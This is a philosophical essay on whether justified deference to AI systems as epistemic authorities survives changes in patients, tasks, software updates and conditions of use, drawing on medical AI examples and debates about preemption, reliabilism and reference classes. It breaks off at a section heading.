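# Whether Justified Trust in an AI System's Judgement Survives a Change of Conditions

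## What it means to treat an AI system as an epistemic authority

An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than a given person to judge questions in some domain, so that the person has reason to defer to it. A doctor is one for most patients. Philosophers developed the idea for human experts, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which judge better than their users in certain tasks. The justification for treating an AI system as an authority comes mainly from its track record, its known successes and failures on past cases. Those cases come from particular places and years, but people go on to use the system elsewhere and later. How much of the justification remains when the conditions change?

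Suppose a hospital buys software to find fractures on CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images). Its managers have read published tests in which the software found more fractures than doctors did, and the night staff soon come to rely on it. But those tests used other hospitals' patients and scanners. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled 44 studies of such software. The software identified 94% of patients with a fracture when the test scans came from the developers' own hospital or study group, and 85% when they came from elsewhere. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the detection rate would drop for a buyer.

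Purchases like this are common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 and that 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Of the hospitals using AI, 88% had tools from third-party developers. Few hospitals seem to test what they buy very thoroughly. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* points to limited evaluation of models on hospitals' own data.

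### Authority for whom, on what, when

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a handbook survey of the philosophical debate, defines a recognised epistemic authority with people in mind. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the definition to software. A source A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and relative to a goal G, if two conditions hold. First, S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's epistemic goals, such as knowing or understanding something. Second, A has this ability because A is in a substantially better epistemic position than S in D at t.

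On this definition, whether something is an authority depends on the person, the subject, the time and the goal. The fracture software may be an authority for a junior doctor but not for a radiologist, and on ribs but not on spines, where Husarek and colleagues found lower sensitivity. Jäger writes that "authority relations are dynamic", because the authority can lose its competence and the layperson can acquire it. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority. The goal matters because a mark on a scan can give a doctor a true belief that a bone is broken without any understanding of why the software marked it.

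The word "substantially" also matters, because it normally excludes small gaps in reliability. If one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, Jäger would not normally call the first an authority. How large the gap must be depends on the circumstances, and *False Authorities* (Jäger, 2024) allows that a small gap may be enough when the stakes are high.

Some philosophers deny that software can be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not establish genuine epistemic expertise, and so rejects the idea that people could be obliged to rely on an accurate system. Lange argues instead that some AI systems clearly serve as authorities already, so a definition that requires beliefs and communicative intentions must be too strict. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar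 view, that a system need not understand the truth if it reliably tracks it. The dispute changes rather little for a doctor, who must still decide whether to act on the software's reading even if they don't consider it an expert. But it does point to a practical difference between human experts and AI systems, since a good human expert will often say that a case is outside their field, and Lange worries that AI systems give few such signs.

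### Granted and warranted authority

The definition requires S's belief to be true, so it separates the authority people grant a source from the authority the source has. Jäger uses the term "false epistemic authority" for a source that people wrongly believe can help them. People easily make this mistake with chatbots. In one small example, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three systems, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably and about equally. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) draws the same distinction, defining trust as a person's decision to rely on a system and trustworthiness as the set of properties that justify relying on it.

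Warrant is what makes deference justified. It includes both the facts about a system's reliability and a person's reasons for believing the system is reliable. The two usually go together, but a change of conditions can make a system less reliable while a person still has good reasons to trust it. As Jäger notes, a person can be justified in believing that a source is an authority even when it is not. When the fracture software arrives, the hospital's managers may have good published evidence that it is reliable and still be wrong about how it will perform on their patients. But once they know that their patients differ from those in the tests, and do nothing to find out whether the difference matters, their reasons weaken too.

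Reasons for trust are easier to find with simpler tools. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is a legitimate authority on sums because people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. Few users understand a diagnostic system this well, so their trust in it has to depend more on its track record.

To defer is to believe or act on a source's judgement because the source gave it. A doctor defers to the software if she sees no crack where it has drawn a box but writes "fracture" anyway, and doesn't defer if she writes it because she sees the crack herself. All 14 commercial products that Husarek and colleagues identified are meant to support a human reader rather than to work alone, but a doctor who stops looking once the software has found nothing is deferring on that scan, regardless of the product's intended use. Authorities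 are useful in large part because they save people from checking. Jäger describes a view of testimony on which the speaker takes over the listener's burden of justifying what was said. But people who check every answer will notice when the answers get worse, whereas people who defer have only general evidence of reliability, which concerns past cases.

Lange therefore limits deference to a system's validated domain, meaning the tasks, populations, times and manner of use in which people have tested it and found it reliable. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists what a diagnostic study should specify, and the list also describes such a domain. It includes the target condition and its alternatives, the care setting, the intended population, the reference standard, and whether the model replaces a human reader, prioritises cases or gives a second opinion.

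*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* pushes the point further. Patient populations vary, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time, so no prediction model is ever truly validated. Taken strictly, that would leave no system inside its validated domain for long. It seems more useful to say that every validation has a place and a date, and supports less the further one goes from them. (Philosophers also disagree about whether an authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons or join them, and about what should suspend deference.)

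### Five kinds of change

The task can change while other conditions stay the same. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, language models now well behind the best. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but were right about what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. Someone who had seen only the first figure might well have trusted their advice on what to do.

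The mix of cases can change while the right answer for each kind of case stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. A review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describes a model that correctly cleared 94% of patients without the condition in its original tests but 70% in a new group of older trauma patients. It found nearly the same share of real cases in both groups. The cause may have been ageing anatomy or poorer scans, so this may not be purely covariate shift. Other models in the review lost about a point of accuracy, and a new group can even be easier. In *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT*, the model did better on new patients than in development. The new patients had all come in short of breath and had the same type of scan, and the radiologists' diagnoses used for comparison were also better.

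Conditions can also change through concept drift, in which the same kinds of cases keep arriving but the right answers change. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, give the example of COVID-19. As the virus mutated, many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value. A model that had learned those symptoms correctly would now be wrong about patients who looked just like the earlier ones.

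The system itself can change. A vendor may retrain the model or move a threshold, so that a scan that triggered a warning last month triggers none today. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) is about users who cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. A doctor learns over months when to trust the software and when to check its output, but after an update that knowledge may no longer apply. Ferrario and Hatherley add that what looks like the same system can behave differently at two sites, for instance because their update schedules differ.

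The last kind of change is in the circumstances of use, meaning the users, the stakes and the effects of the system's own output. Bean and colleagues also gave their three models to members of the British public. People working with the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Accuracy fell partly because users left out symptoms, and partly because the right condition often came up in the conversation but not in the user's final answer.

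An AI system can lose its epistemic authority when the stakes rise, even if its accuracy stays the same, because a person whose life depends on an answer has reason to choose sources more carefully. Using a model can also change what it predicts. For example, governments use epidemiological models to decide when to end lockdowns, and those decisions alter the epidemic. Grote and colleagues call this performativity.

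### A worked example

A hospital with new software often faces several of these changes at once, which makes it hard to tell which one reduced accuracy. The arithmetic of a change in the mix of cases is simple when that change is considered alone.

Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and its user is right on 80% of both. At one hospital, 900 of every 1,000 cases are routine. The system gets 855 of the routine cases and 60 of the unusual ones right, for a total of 915. The user alone would get 800 right. If the user must either follow the system every time or ignore it, they should follow it.

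At another hospital, perhaps one that takes difficult referrals, only 400 cases in 1,000 are routine. The system gets 380 of those right and 360 of the 600 unusual ones, for a total of 740. The user still gets 800 right, so someone who defers to the system here makes 60 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than someone who ignores it. The software and its accuracy on each kind of case have not changed.

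If r is the share of routine cases, the system's overall accuracy is 0.60 + 0.35r. That equals the user's 0.80 when r is 4/7, or about 57%. On Jäger's definition, the system stops being an authority a little before r falls that far, because with 60% routine cases it is 81% accurate to the user's 80%, and one percentage point is hardly a substantial advantage.

A user who can tell routine cases from unusual ones can do better than either policy by following the system on routine cases and their own judgement on the rest. This gives 935 right answers per thousand at the first hospital and 860 at the second. If the two kinds of case are considered separately, the system is an authority at both hospitals, but only on routine cases. A buyer who knows only the headline figure of 91.5% cannot work this out, and users cannot always recognise an unusual case.

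These results depend as much on the user's 80% as on anything about the system. If the user's figure were 93%, the software would not be an authority even at the first hospital. Real comparisons also depend on the human figure. Husarek and colleagues put the pooled sensitivity of commercial fracture software at 77% and that of unaided human readers at 83%. These numbers also come from different studies, with wide and overlapping margins of error, so they do not show that the products are worse than doctors. But they suggest that a buyer who compared the 94% from developers' own tests with the human 83% could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

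An AI system can also gain authority because its user gets worse. Lange discusses "expertise atrophy", the worry that specialists who consistently defer will lose the skill to check or challenge the system's output. Suppose the accuracy of the user at the second hospital falls from 80% to 65%. The system, at 74%, is now clearly more accurate, so deferring to it has become reasonable even though the software hasn't improved. By deferring, the hospital gets 740 of every 1,000 cases right, compared with the 800 its own staff used to get right.

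## Philosophical arguments about when deference should stop

The hospital in that example could only follow the software on every case or ignore it. A doctor reading a single scan can also weigh the software's reading alongside her own, but philosophers disagree about whether she should. Preemption is the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on the question. On the total-evidence view, she should consider the judgement together with her own reasons. The choice matters when conditions change, because her own reading of the scan is one of the few things that might alert her to the change.

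### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Lange restates it for AI systems. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The source has judged questions of this kind more reliably than you have.
2. So it is more likely than you to be right about the next question of this kind.
3. If you weigh your own reasons against its verdict, you will sometimes depart from it, and those departures will be wrong more often than right.
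4. So if you want true beliefs, you should adopt its verdict and set your own reasons aside.

The figures from the hospital example show why this is persuasive. On routine cases the system was right 95% of the time and the user 80%. Suppose every answer is yes or no and the two make their mistakes independently. They will then disagree in about 23 of every 100 routine cases, and the system will be right in 19 of those. A user who overrules it every time they disagree will get 15 fewer answers right than one who always defers, and a user who overrules it at random half the time will get seven or eight fewer.

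On unusual cases, where the system is right only 60% of the time, the system and the user disagree in 44 cases out of 100, and the user is right in 32 of those. Premise 1 can still be true of the system's whole record, because most of those cases were routine, but premise 2 is false of the next unusual case. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 only if the next question comes from the same domain as the record and nothing relevant has changed since. The words "of this kind" don't state that condition explicitly, and it is often hard to say which past cases they cover.

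Premise 3 assumes that the user cannot tell when she is right to depart from the system's judgement. The user who could tell routine cases from unusual ones did better than one who always deferred. A preemptionist can accept that result because being able to sort the cases is knowledge about where the system is reliable, and preemption sets aside only the user's reasons about the question itself.

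Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, builds a limit on deference into his definition of an expert. *Preemptive Authority* defines an expert as someone more reliable than a given person at judging about a domain with that domain's methods and the relevant input. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson, but once the comet is in the sky she is no better at spotting it. Grundmann uses Ptolemy to show that expertise can also be limited to a period. Ptolemy was an expert in his day because he reasoned well and had more astronomical evidence than most people, although his judgements would be less reliable than a modern layperson's. Grundmann adds that Ptolemy would be an expert today if he lived now with today's evidence. A model trained on data up to a certain year is in a similar position, and giving it current data may or may not restore its advantage.

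### What a preemptionist can still use

Under preemption, a person can still change their mind about a source if they learn of a defeater, which is information that takes away a justification. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for trusting a source without showing that its answer is false. In Grundmann's example, Fred sees widgets that look red, and a colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

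According to Constantin and Grundmann, an authority's judgement undercuts a layperson's own reasons. When she learns what the authority believes, she also gets reason to think that it has evaluated her evidence better than she could. If she adds her own assessment, she risks counting the same evidence twice or weighing it badly. Her reasons about the question therefore no longer count, but her reasons about the source still do. If a doctor relies on software to read scans, news that the vendor has moved a threshold or that the hospital has bought a different scanner can undercut the software's authority. The doctor may then go back to relying on what she sees.

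Grundmann's argument has three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to believe that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is judging outside the domain, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers. His example is a pupil, Sara, who hears of Einstein's claim about simultaneity and can assume that he had considered everything she knows about it. A doctor often can't assume this about fracture software. If the program receives only the image, it has no information about how the patient fell or which rib hurts when the doctor presses on it. For such tools, the first condition fails even before circumstances change.

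The second condition covers people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not, a failing Nathan Ballantyne discusses in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). One of his cases is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Pauling's excellent record in chemistry gave little support to his medical claims. Someone who knows that Pauling was a chemist can at least see that he had left his field, but a chatbot that answers questions about chemistry, medicine and law in the same fluent style gives users no comparable sign that it has left the area where it is competent.

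Preemptionists disagree about whether an absurd answer can itself be a reason to withdraw deference. Zagzebski thinks it can, as when a doctor prescribes thousands of pills, and writes that "the judgment that someone is an authority can be withdrawn". Grundmann replies that if deferring to the doctor means giving the patient's own medical reasons no weight, those reasons cannot justify withdrawing deference. Similarly, if we are told that a red lamp is lighting some widgets, their looking red is no evidence against that report, however often we look. In Grundmann's view, the patient needs reasons from outside medicine, such as the fact that nobody has ever heard of such a prescription. He accepts that in an isolated community without such information, it could be rational to believe the doctor.

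Most people will find that hard to accept, and it would seriously handicap someone using an AI system whose accuracy is falling. The earliest sign of trouble is often a series of outputs that look wrong to the user. On Grundmann's view, she can't treat this as evidence against the system and must wait for other evidence, such as patients who come back with fractures that the software missed. But he concedes in a footnote that where the evidence of expertise is weak, the expert's judgement only partly defeats the layperson's reasons, and she may sometimes reject an outrageous answer because it is outrageous. A known change of conditions weakens that evidence, so even on his view, the user's own reasons should regain some weight as soon as she learns that the patients or the software have changed.

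### Weighing the source against one's own reasons

Defenders of the total-evidence view, among them Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger, treat an authority's judgement as one very weighty reason among others. Lackey mainly objects that preemption leaves a person unable to reject obviously false testimony, and can trap people in communities that have taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, considers the case in which the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Preemption would have the layperson replace her good reasons with the mere fact that the authority shares her belief. If the authority later loses its standing, that fact stops supporting her belief. Grundmann replies that she may have been right by luck, so the expert is still the safer basis. He also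 points out that she still has the preempted reasons in mind, so she could presumably rely on them again if she hasn't forgotten them.

The two views lead to the same decision more often than the debate suggests. Suppose that, in a routine case, the software marks a fracture and the doctor sees none, with even odds beforehand and independent errors. A reading that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of a fracture by 19, and a contrary reading that is right 80% of the time divides them by 4. Weighing both readings therefore gives odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83%, while a preemptionist would be 95% confident. Either way, the doctor would treat the patient as having a fracture. The views lead to different decisions when the doctor's own evidence is unusually strong. If her contrary readings are right 99% of the time on this type of bone, weighing the evidence gives odds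 of about five to one against a fracture, and she should overrule the software.

These calculations use the software's old accuracy. If its accuracy on the cases now arriving has fallen to 60% and the doctor doesn't know, she will give it too much weight and follow it in every ordinary disagreement, just as a preemptionist would. Keeping her own reasons doesn't prevent this by itself, but it lets her notice that she now disagrees with the software in 44 cases out of 100, up from 23. She can't tell from the count which of them has got worse, but it is a good reason to check. A preemptionist might say that she can keep this count too, as a fact about two readers, without relying on any of her readings. She would still have to read every scan, though, and deferring was partly meant to save that work.

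Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, also object to preemption on formal grounds. They argue that it is false given reasonable assumptions from reliabilism, the theory that justified beliefs come from reliable processes. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of preemption, under which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

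### Lange's four triggers

Lange offers a total-evidence view for AI systems. A user should withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- **Signs of unreliability:** evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
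- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

His rule ends with "Otherwise, U defers to AEA", where U is the user and AEA is an artificial epistemic authority. This clause brings him very close to the view he rejects. Grundmann would also stop deferring to a source that is outside its domain or has a documented bias. He does not treat other experts' opinions as preempted, and preemption does not cover evidence that the expert has not considered. If none of the four triggers applies, the system has probably already taken the user's remaining reasons into account, and on both views she should follow it.

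Lange and Grundmann still differ somewhat on what can set off the second trigger. Lange wants users to stay engaged and assess reliability continuously, so presumably a radiologist who keeps finding the software's marks in implausible places may treat them as recurring errors. Grundmann would want the errors confirmed in some way that doesn't depend on the radiologist's reading of the same scans. On this point Lange's view seems better suited to changing conditions, at least for users with some skill. A patient who finds a diagnosis implausible has much less reason to trust that reaction. Grundmann warns that expert judgements, being unfamiliar, often seem false to laypeople, and cites studies in which incompetent people failed to recognise their own incompetence.

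The triggers also don't settle what a user should do after withholding deference. A doctor who suspends judgement about a fracture still has to treat the patient or send them home. Domain mismatch removes the evidence that the system is better than the user, but it doesn't show that the system is worse. At the second hospital in the earlier example, it was a good reason to ignore the software only until the staff's own accuracy fell.

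### Noticing that the domain has changed

Lange words the first trigger differently from the second. The trigger for signs of unreliability applies only when there is evidence, but the one for domain mismatch applies whenever the question in fact lies outside the validated domain. A user can therefore break the rule without any way of knowing it. Rewording the mismatch trigger to apply only when she has reason to suspect a mismatch would let her go on deferring through every change she failed to notice. The problem is worse with an opaque system, one whose workings even its makers can't readily interpret, because nobody can say exactly which features of a case it depends on. A new brand of scanner might make no difference, while a change in how technicians position the patient might ruin the system's accuracy.

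Laypeople face a version of this problem with human experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interests and biases, and track records. Goldman notes that novices can sometimes check a track record without any expertise. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day, even if they couldn't have predicted it.

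Most of these help less when the question is whether an AI system still works. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a 2022 Cambridge doctoral thesis, describes why explanations are of limited use. If a physician explains a cancer treatment in enough detail to justify it, the patient probably lacks the expertise to recognise the justification. Agreement between two systems means little if both were trained on similar data, since the same change may make both wrong. Disagreement is more informative, but Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disputes between experts. A layperson who sees two authorities disagree can withhold deference, as Lange recommends, without knowing which one to follow.

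That leaves appraisals and track records, and both go out of date. The eclipse test still works if a layperson can see the outcome quickly and plainly, as with a weather forecast. It works much less well for a scan that the software cleared, because the patient may go home without anyone learning whether the software was right. A layperson will usually depend on someone else, such as a hospital physicist or a regulator, to notice a mismatch, and should want to know whether anyone has that job.

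### Trusting a source on some questions only

*Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) gives a formal model of limited trust. In its example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a viral infection and also gives an opinion on her necklace. The patient should believe the diagnosis and more or less ignore the opinion. In the model, she groups together the possible situations that she doesn't trust the doctor to tell apart. Suppose the doctor reports that she is infected and that the necklace is fake. She trusts the doctor to distinguish infection from health but not diamonds from glass, so she widens the report to include every situation in which she is infected, whatever the necklace is made of, and revises her beliefs with this weaker report. The grouping represents the expertise she perceives the doctor to have. If the doctor's real competence shrinks and she keeps the old grouping, she will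 believe more of what the doctor says than she should.

Other models use probabilities. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) studies a principle called Total Trust, which Dorst and colleagues proposed in 2021. Roughly, you totally trust a source about a quantity if, for any number t, your estimate would be at least t after learning that the source's estimate is at least t, and likewise for "at most t". The local form of the principle covers a single quantity, such as whether it will rain. Trusting a source in this way is equivalent to expecting it to be at least as accurate as you are about that quantity, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if every coherent person expects their own estimate to score better on it than any other number would.

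This kind of trust also has a practical meaning. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a person "values" an agent if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting it choose as by choosing herself. The paper notes that total trust is rare in practice and explores weaker conditions.

A change of conditions can break local trust. Suppose a program gives each scan a probability of fracture. At the old hospital, four-fifths of the scans it scored at 0.8 or above did show a fracture. At a new hospital, where fractures are rarer, only half of them do. A doctor who knows this should put the chance of fracture at 0.5 when she learns that a scan scored at least 0.8, which violates Total Trust. Now suppose immediate treatment gains 40 points for a patient with a fracture and loses 60 points for a patient without one. Treating everyone in the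 high-scoring group gains an average of 20 points per patient at the old hospital but loses 10 at the new one. The doctor should stop letting the program decide, although a high score may still be a good reason to look more closely. A doctor who hasn't heard that fractures are rarer at the new hospital can satisfy Total Trust and still lose an average of 10 points per patient, because the principle concerns her expectations about the program rather than its actual accuracy.

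### Expert, instrument or neither

How a change affects deference also depends on what kind of source an AI system is. People expect a human expert to know roughly where their own competence ends. For an instrument, they look up the calibrated range. A mercury thermometer is useless below about −39°C, where mercury freezes, and nobody expects it to give a warning.

Rico Hauswald, whose position Lange draws on, also counts some AI systems as authorities because they are better placed than their users. On this account, a system stops being an authority as soon as it loses that advantage. The account does not require the system to recognise its own limits, so someone else has to keep measuring the advantage.

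Ferrario, Termine and Facchini reply in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. At most, according to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, AI systems can hold weak authority in certain contexts. But the paper allows that a person who has properly mastered a system can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. If so, a change in the person matters as much as a change in the software. A radiologist who has used a program for three years may form an expert pair with it, while the locum who replaces her for August may not, even on the same scans. The person in the pair would also supply the knowledge of limits that the software lacks, as long as that person's skill lasts.

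Human experts and AI systems are both somewhat opaque to laypeople, and some philosophers infer from this comparison that laypeople may trust both in the same blind way. Boisseau (2026) disputes the inference in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison was meant to show only that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They add that a source can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". If an AI system is partly each, a user facing a change of conditions might need both kinds of check, a tested range and some way of finding out when a particular case falls outside it.

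Another objection starts from the view, discussed in Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, that scientists can trust one another only where people can be held accountable. An AI application can't be held accountable, so on this view scientists can rely on it but not trust it. A consultant who works outside her specialty can lose her reputation or her licence, which gives her a reason to stay within it. With software, only the people who make, sell or install it can face that pressure.

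Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning models, the large neural networks behind most current AI, fit neither the category of instruments nor that of experts. Some instruments are reliable because a physical process connects them to the world. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on their telescopes without understanding the optics, once they had established the limits within which the telescopes worked. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, are reliable because people know the principles behind the procedure and when those principles apply. An expert is reliable because there are good reasons for her claims, which other experts can examine. A deep learning model has no direct causal link to the world like a telescope's, and nobody can yet extract general principles or reasons from it for others to assess.

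Duede also denies that past accuracy alone can justify relying on a neural network. Models that score equally well in testing can behave very differently in use, and in many domains rare cases turn up more often than a test set would suggest. He still thinks experiments on the models themselves can justify scientists in relying on them. The idea of a calibrated range is harder to apply to a neural network than to a thermometer, because a thermometer's range is a stretch of a single scale that anyone can read, while the conditions under which a neural network works may depend on features that nobody has thought to record.

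The philosopher Baron claims that a sound inductive basis, such as a good record, can justify trusting an AI system that nobody can explain. Fan replies that a system's opacity rules out such trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, a hospital can justifiably rely on software that it doesn't understand, but it still has to find out whether the software's record is a sound basis for trusting it with current patients.

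## Which past cases count as the system's record

Even if an AI system's record can justify trust, someone has to decide which past cases belong to it. A hospital might count every scan that the software has read anywhere, or only this year's scans from its own machines, and the two counts may support different decisions. Philosophers found this problem in reliabilism, a theory of justification, long before AI systems were common.

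### One belief, many processes

Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Ordinary perception and memory pass this test, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the required share of true beliefs is vague, but presumably well above half. Reliability can mean either how often the process has produced true beliefs or its propensity to produce them, including in situations that haven't arisen. A track record gives only the frequency, but someone deciding whether to keep deferring to a system under new conditions needs to know the propensity.

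The theory suits AI systems because a user who cannot follow how a system works can still learn how often it is right. But every process fits many descriptions, and its reliability depends on which one we choose. Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. She formed this belief by sight, and also by judging a tree from the shape of its leaves. Because she was looking through glass, she was also identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at. Whether the theory counts her belief as justified depends on which of these processes has to be reliable.

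Conee and Feldman set three conditions for an answer. It must be a general rule, so that we can't pick a description in each case to get the verdict we wanted. It must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. And it must reach those verdicts by appealing to reliability, without relying on another standard such as having good evidence. They compare a reliabilist who has no such rule to someone who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then looks at the winners to decide which type was suitable. A software vendor does much the same if it tests a product on many groups of patients and then advertises the results from the group where it performed best.

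They thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak". Philosophers have since proposed several solutions, but according to an overview on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, it is still unclear whether any succeeds.

### One answer, four records

Statisticians have a closely related problem in choosing a reference class, the set of cases over which a system's reliability is counted, because any single case belongs to many such sets. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, discusses the American trial of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the court needed to estimate the total amount he had smuggled. It first multiplied 427.7 by eight, but that judgment was vacated for lack of "specific evidence". The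 next estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. It could instead have used all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, and the class of toll collectors would have given a very different estimate.

An AI system's answer raises the same question. Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the answer is yes. The figures below are invented, but all four rows could be true of that one answer.

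| The process that produced the answer | Past answers checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Language models answering questions | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| This model answering questions | 50,000 | 85% |
| This model answering questions about drug interactions | 800 | 95% |
| This model answering questions about drug interactions this year | 10 | 80% |

A pharmacist who would accept an answer from a 95% reliable source might well look it up if the source were only 80% reliable.

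According to Buchholz, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. With 760 right answers out of 800, the model's true accuracy on drug interactions probably lies between 93% and 97%, but with eight out of ten, it could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A model that was still 95% accurate would get at least two out of ten wrong about 9% of the time, so this year's poor figure is only weak evidence that anything has changed.

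Wesley Salmon added that we should divide cases only by features that affect the outcome. If the year makes no difference, setting aside the older answers wastes 790 good cases. If many new drugs have come onto the market, keeping all the older answers could be dangerous. The pharmacist could compromise by counting each older answer as, say, a twentieth of a recent one, which would put the model's accuracy at about 92%. But that weight is a guess about how much last year's questions resemble this year's, and ten recent answers are too few to confirm it.

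Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can avoid this trade-off in some settings, because they can use a great many features of each case and still predict new cases well. That may help a network make a prediction about a particular patient, but the hospital still has to decide which of the network's past predictions to count when judging the network itself.

### Counting only similar cases

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, offers an answer designed for AI systems. He considers a user who believes a system's outputs while knowing little more than that someone tested it and found it accurate. He argues that virtually every machine-learning system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, which an image classifier will usually label as some object anyway. Classifiers also fail on sensible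 images. In a 2019 experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, a model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. Newer models may well do better on these pictures, but Buijsman's argument depends only on failures being common somewhere among the possible inputs.

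Yet people do seem to get justified beliefs from such systems. If they do, reliability cannot depend on all possible inputs, and Buijsman concludes that it should be measured only over cases similar to the present one.

Buijsman argues against describing the process more narrowly, as "believing this system about upright vehicles". Most accounts of what makes two processes the same look at what happens in the believer's mind, and a user who sees only the output does the same thing whether the bus is upright or overturned. Another account divides processes by every factor that affects their accuracy, which allows descriptions that are too narrow. Someone who multiplies by adding the two numbers gets 2 × 2 right and nearly everything else wrong, yet "adding to find 2 × 2" would count as a perfectly reliable process. Buijsman therefore requires us to choose a range of reasonable size, without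 looking at where the system succeeds.

Buijsman's range includes only cases in which the input is similar to the present one and the belief has similar content. When a system says there is a hammer in a picture, the relevant cases are those in which it says "hammer" and those in which it should have. Its success with teapots doesn't count. The system's reliability within the range must also have a cause other than luck, such as training on cases of that sort. Buijsman applies this to software that guessed people's gender from photographs. It was about 99% accurate for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group on which it did worst. On his view, a user could be justified in believing its output about one face and not about the next, even though the user did nothing differently.

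#### When the right answers change

Buijsman also recognises that a system can be reliable over its history and unreliable now. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, software predicted demand accurately enough for retailers to use it when ordering stock. When people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks, its predictions became badly wrong. Fraud-detection software had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but this stopped being a useful sign once many honest customers were making such purchases.

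He leaves the choice of time frame open, and restricting attention to similar inputs doesn't settle it. The garden purchases of 2019 and 2020 may look identical to the software, but the right answer has changed. This is concept drift, and a measure of similarity based only on inputs will count the old successes as fully relevant.

#### Who decides what is similar?

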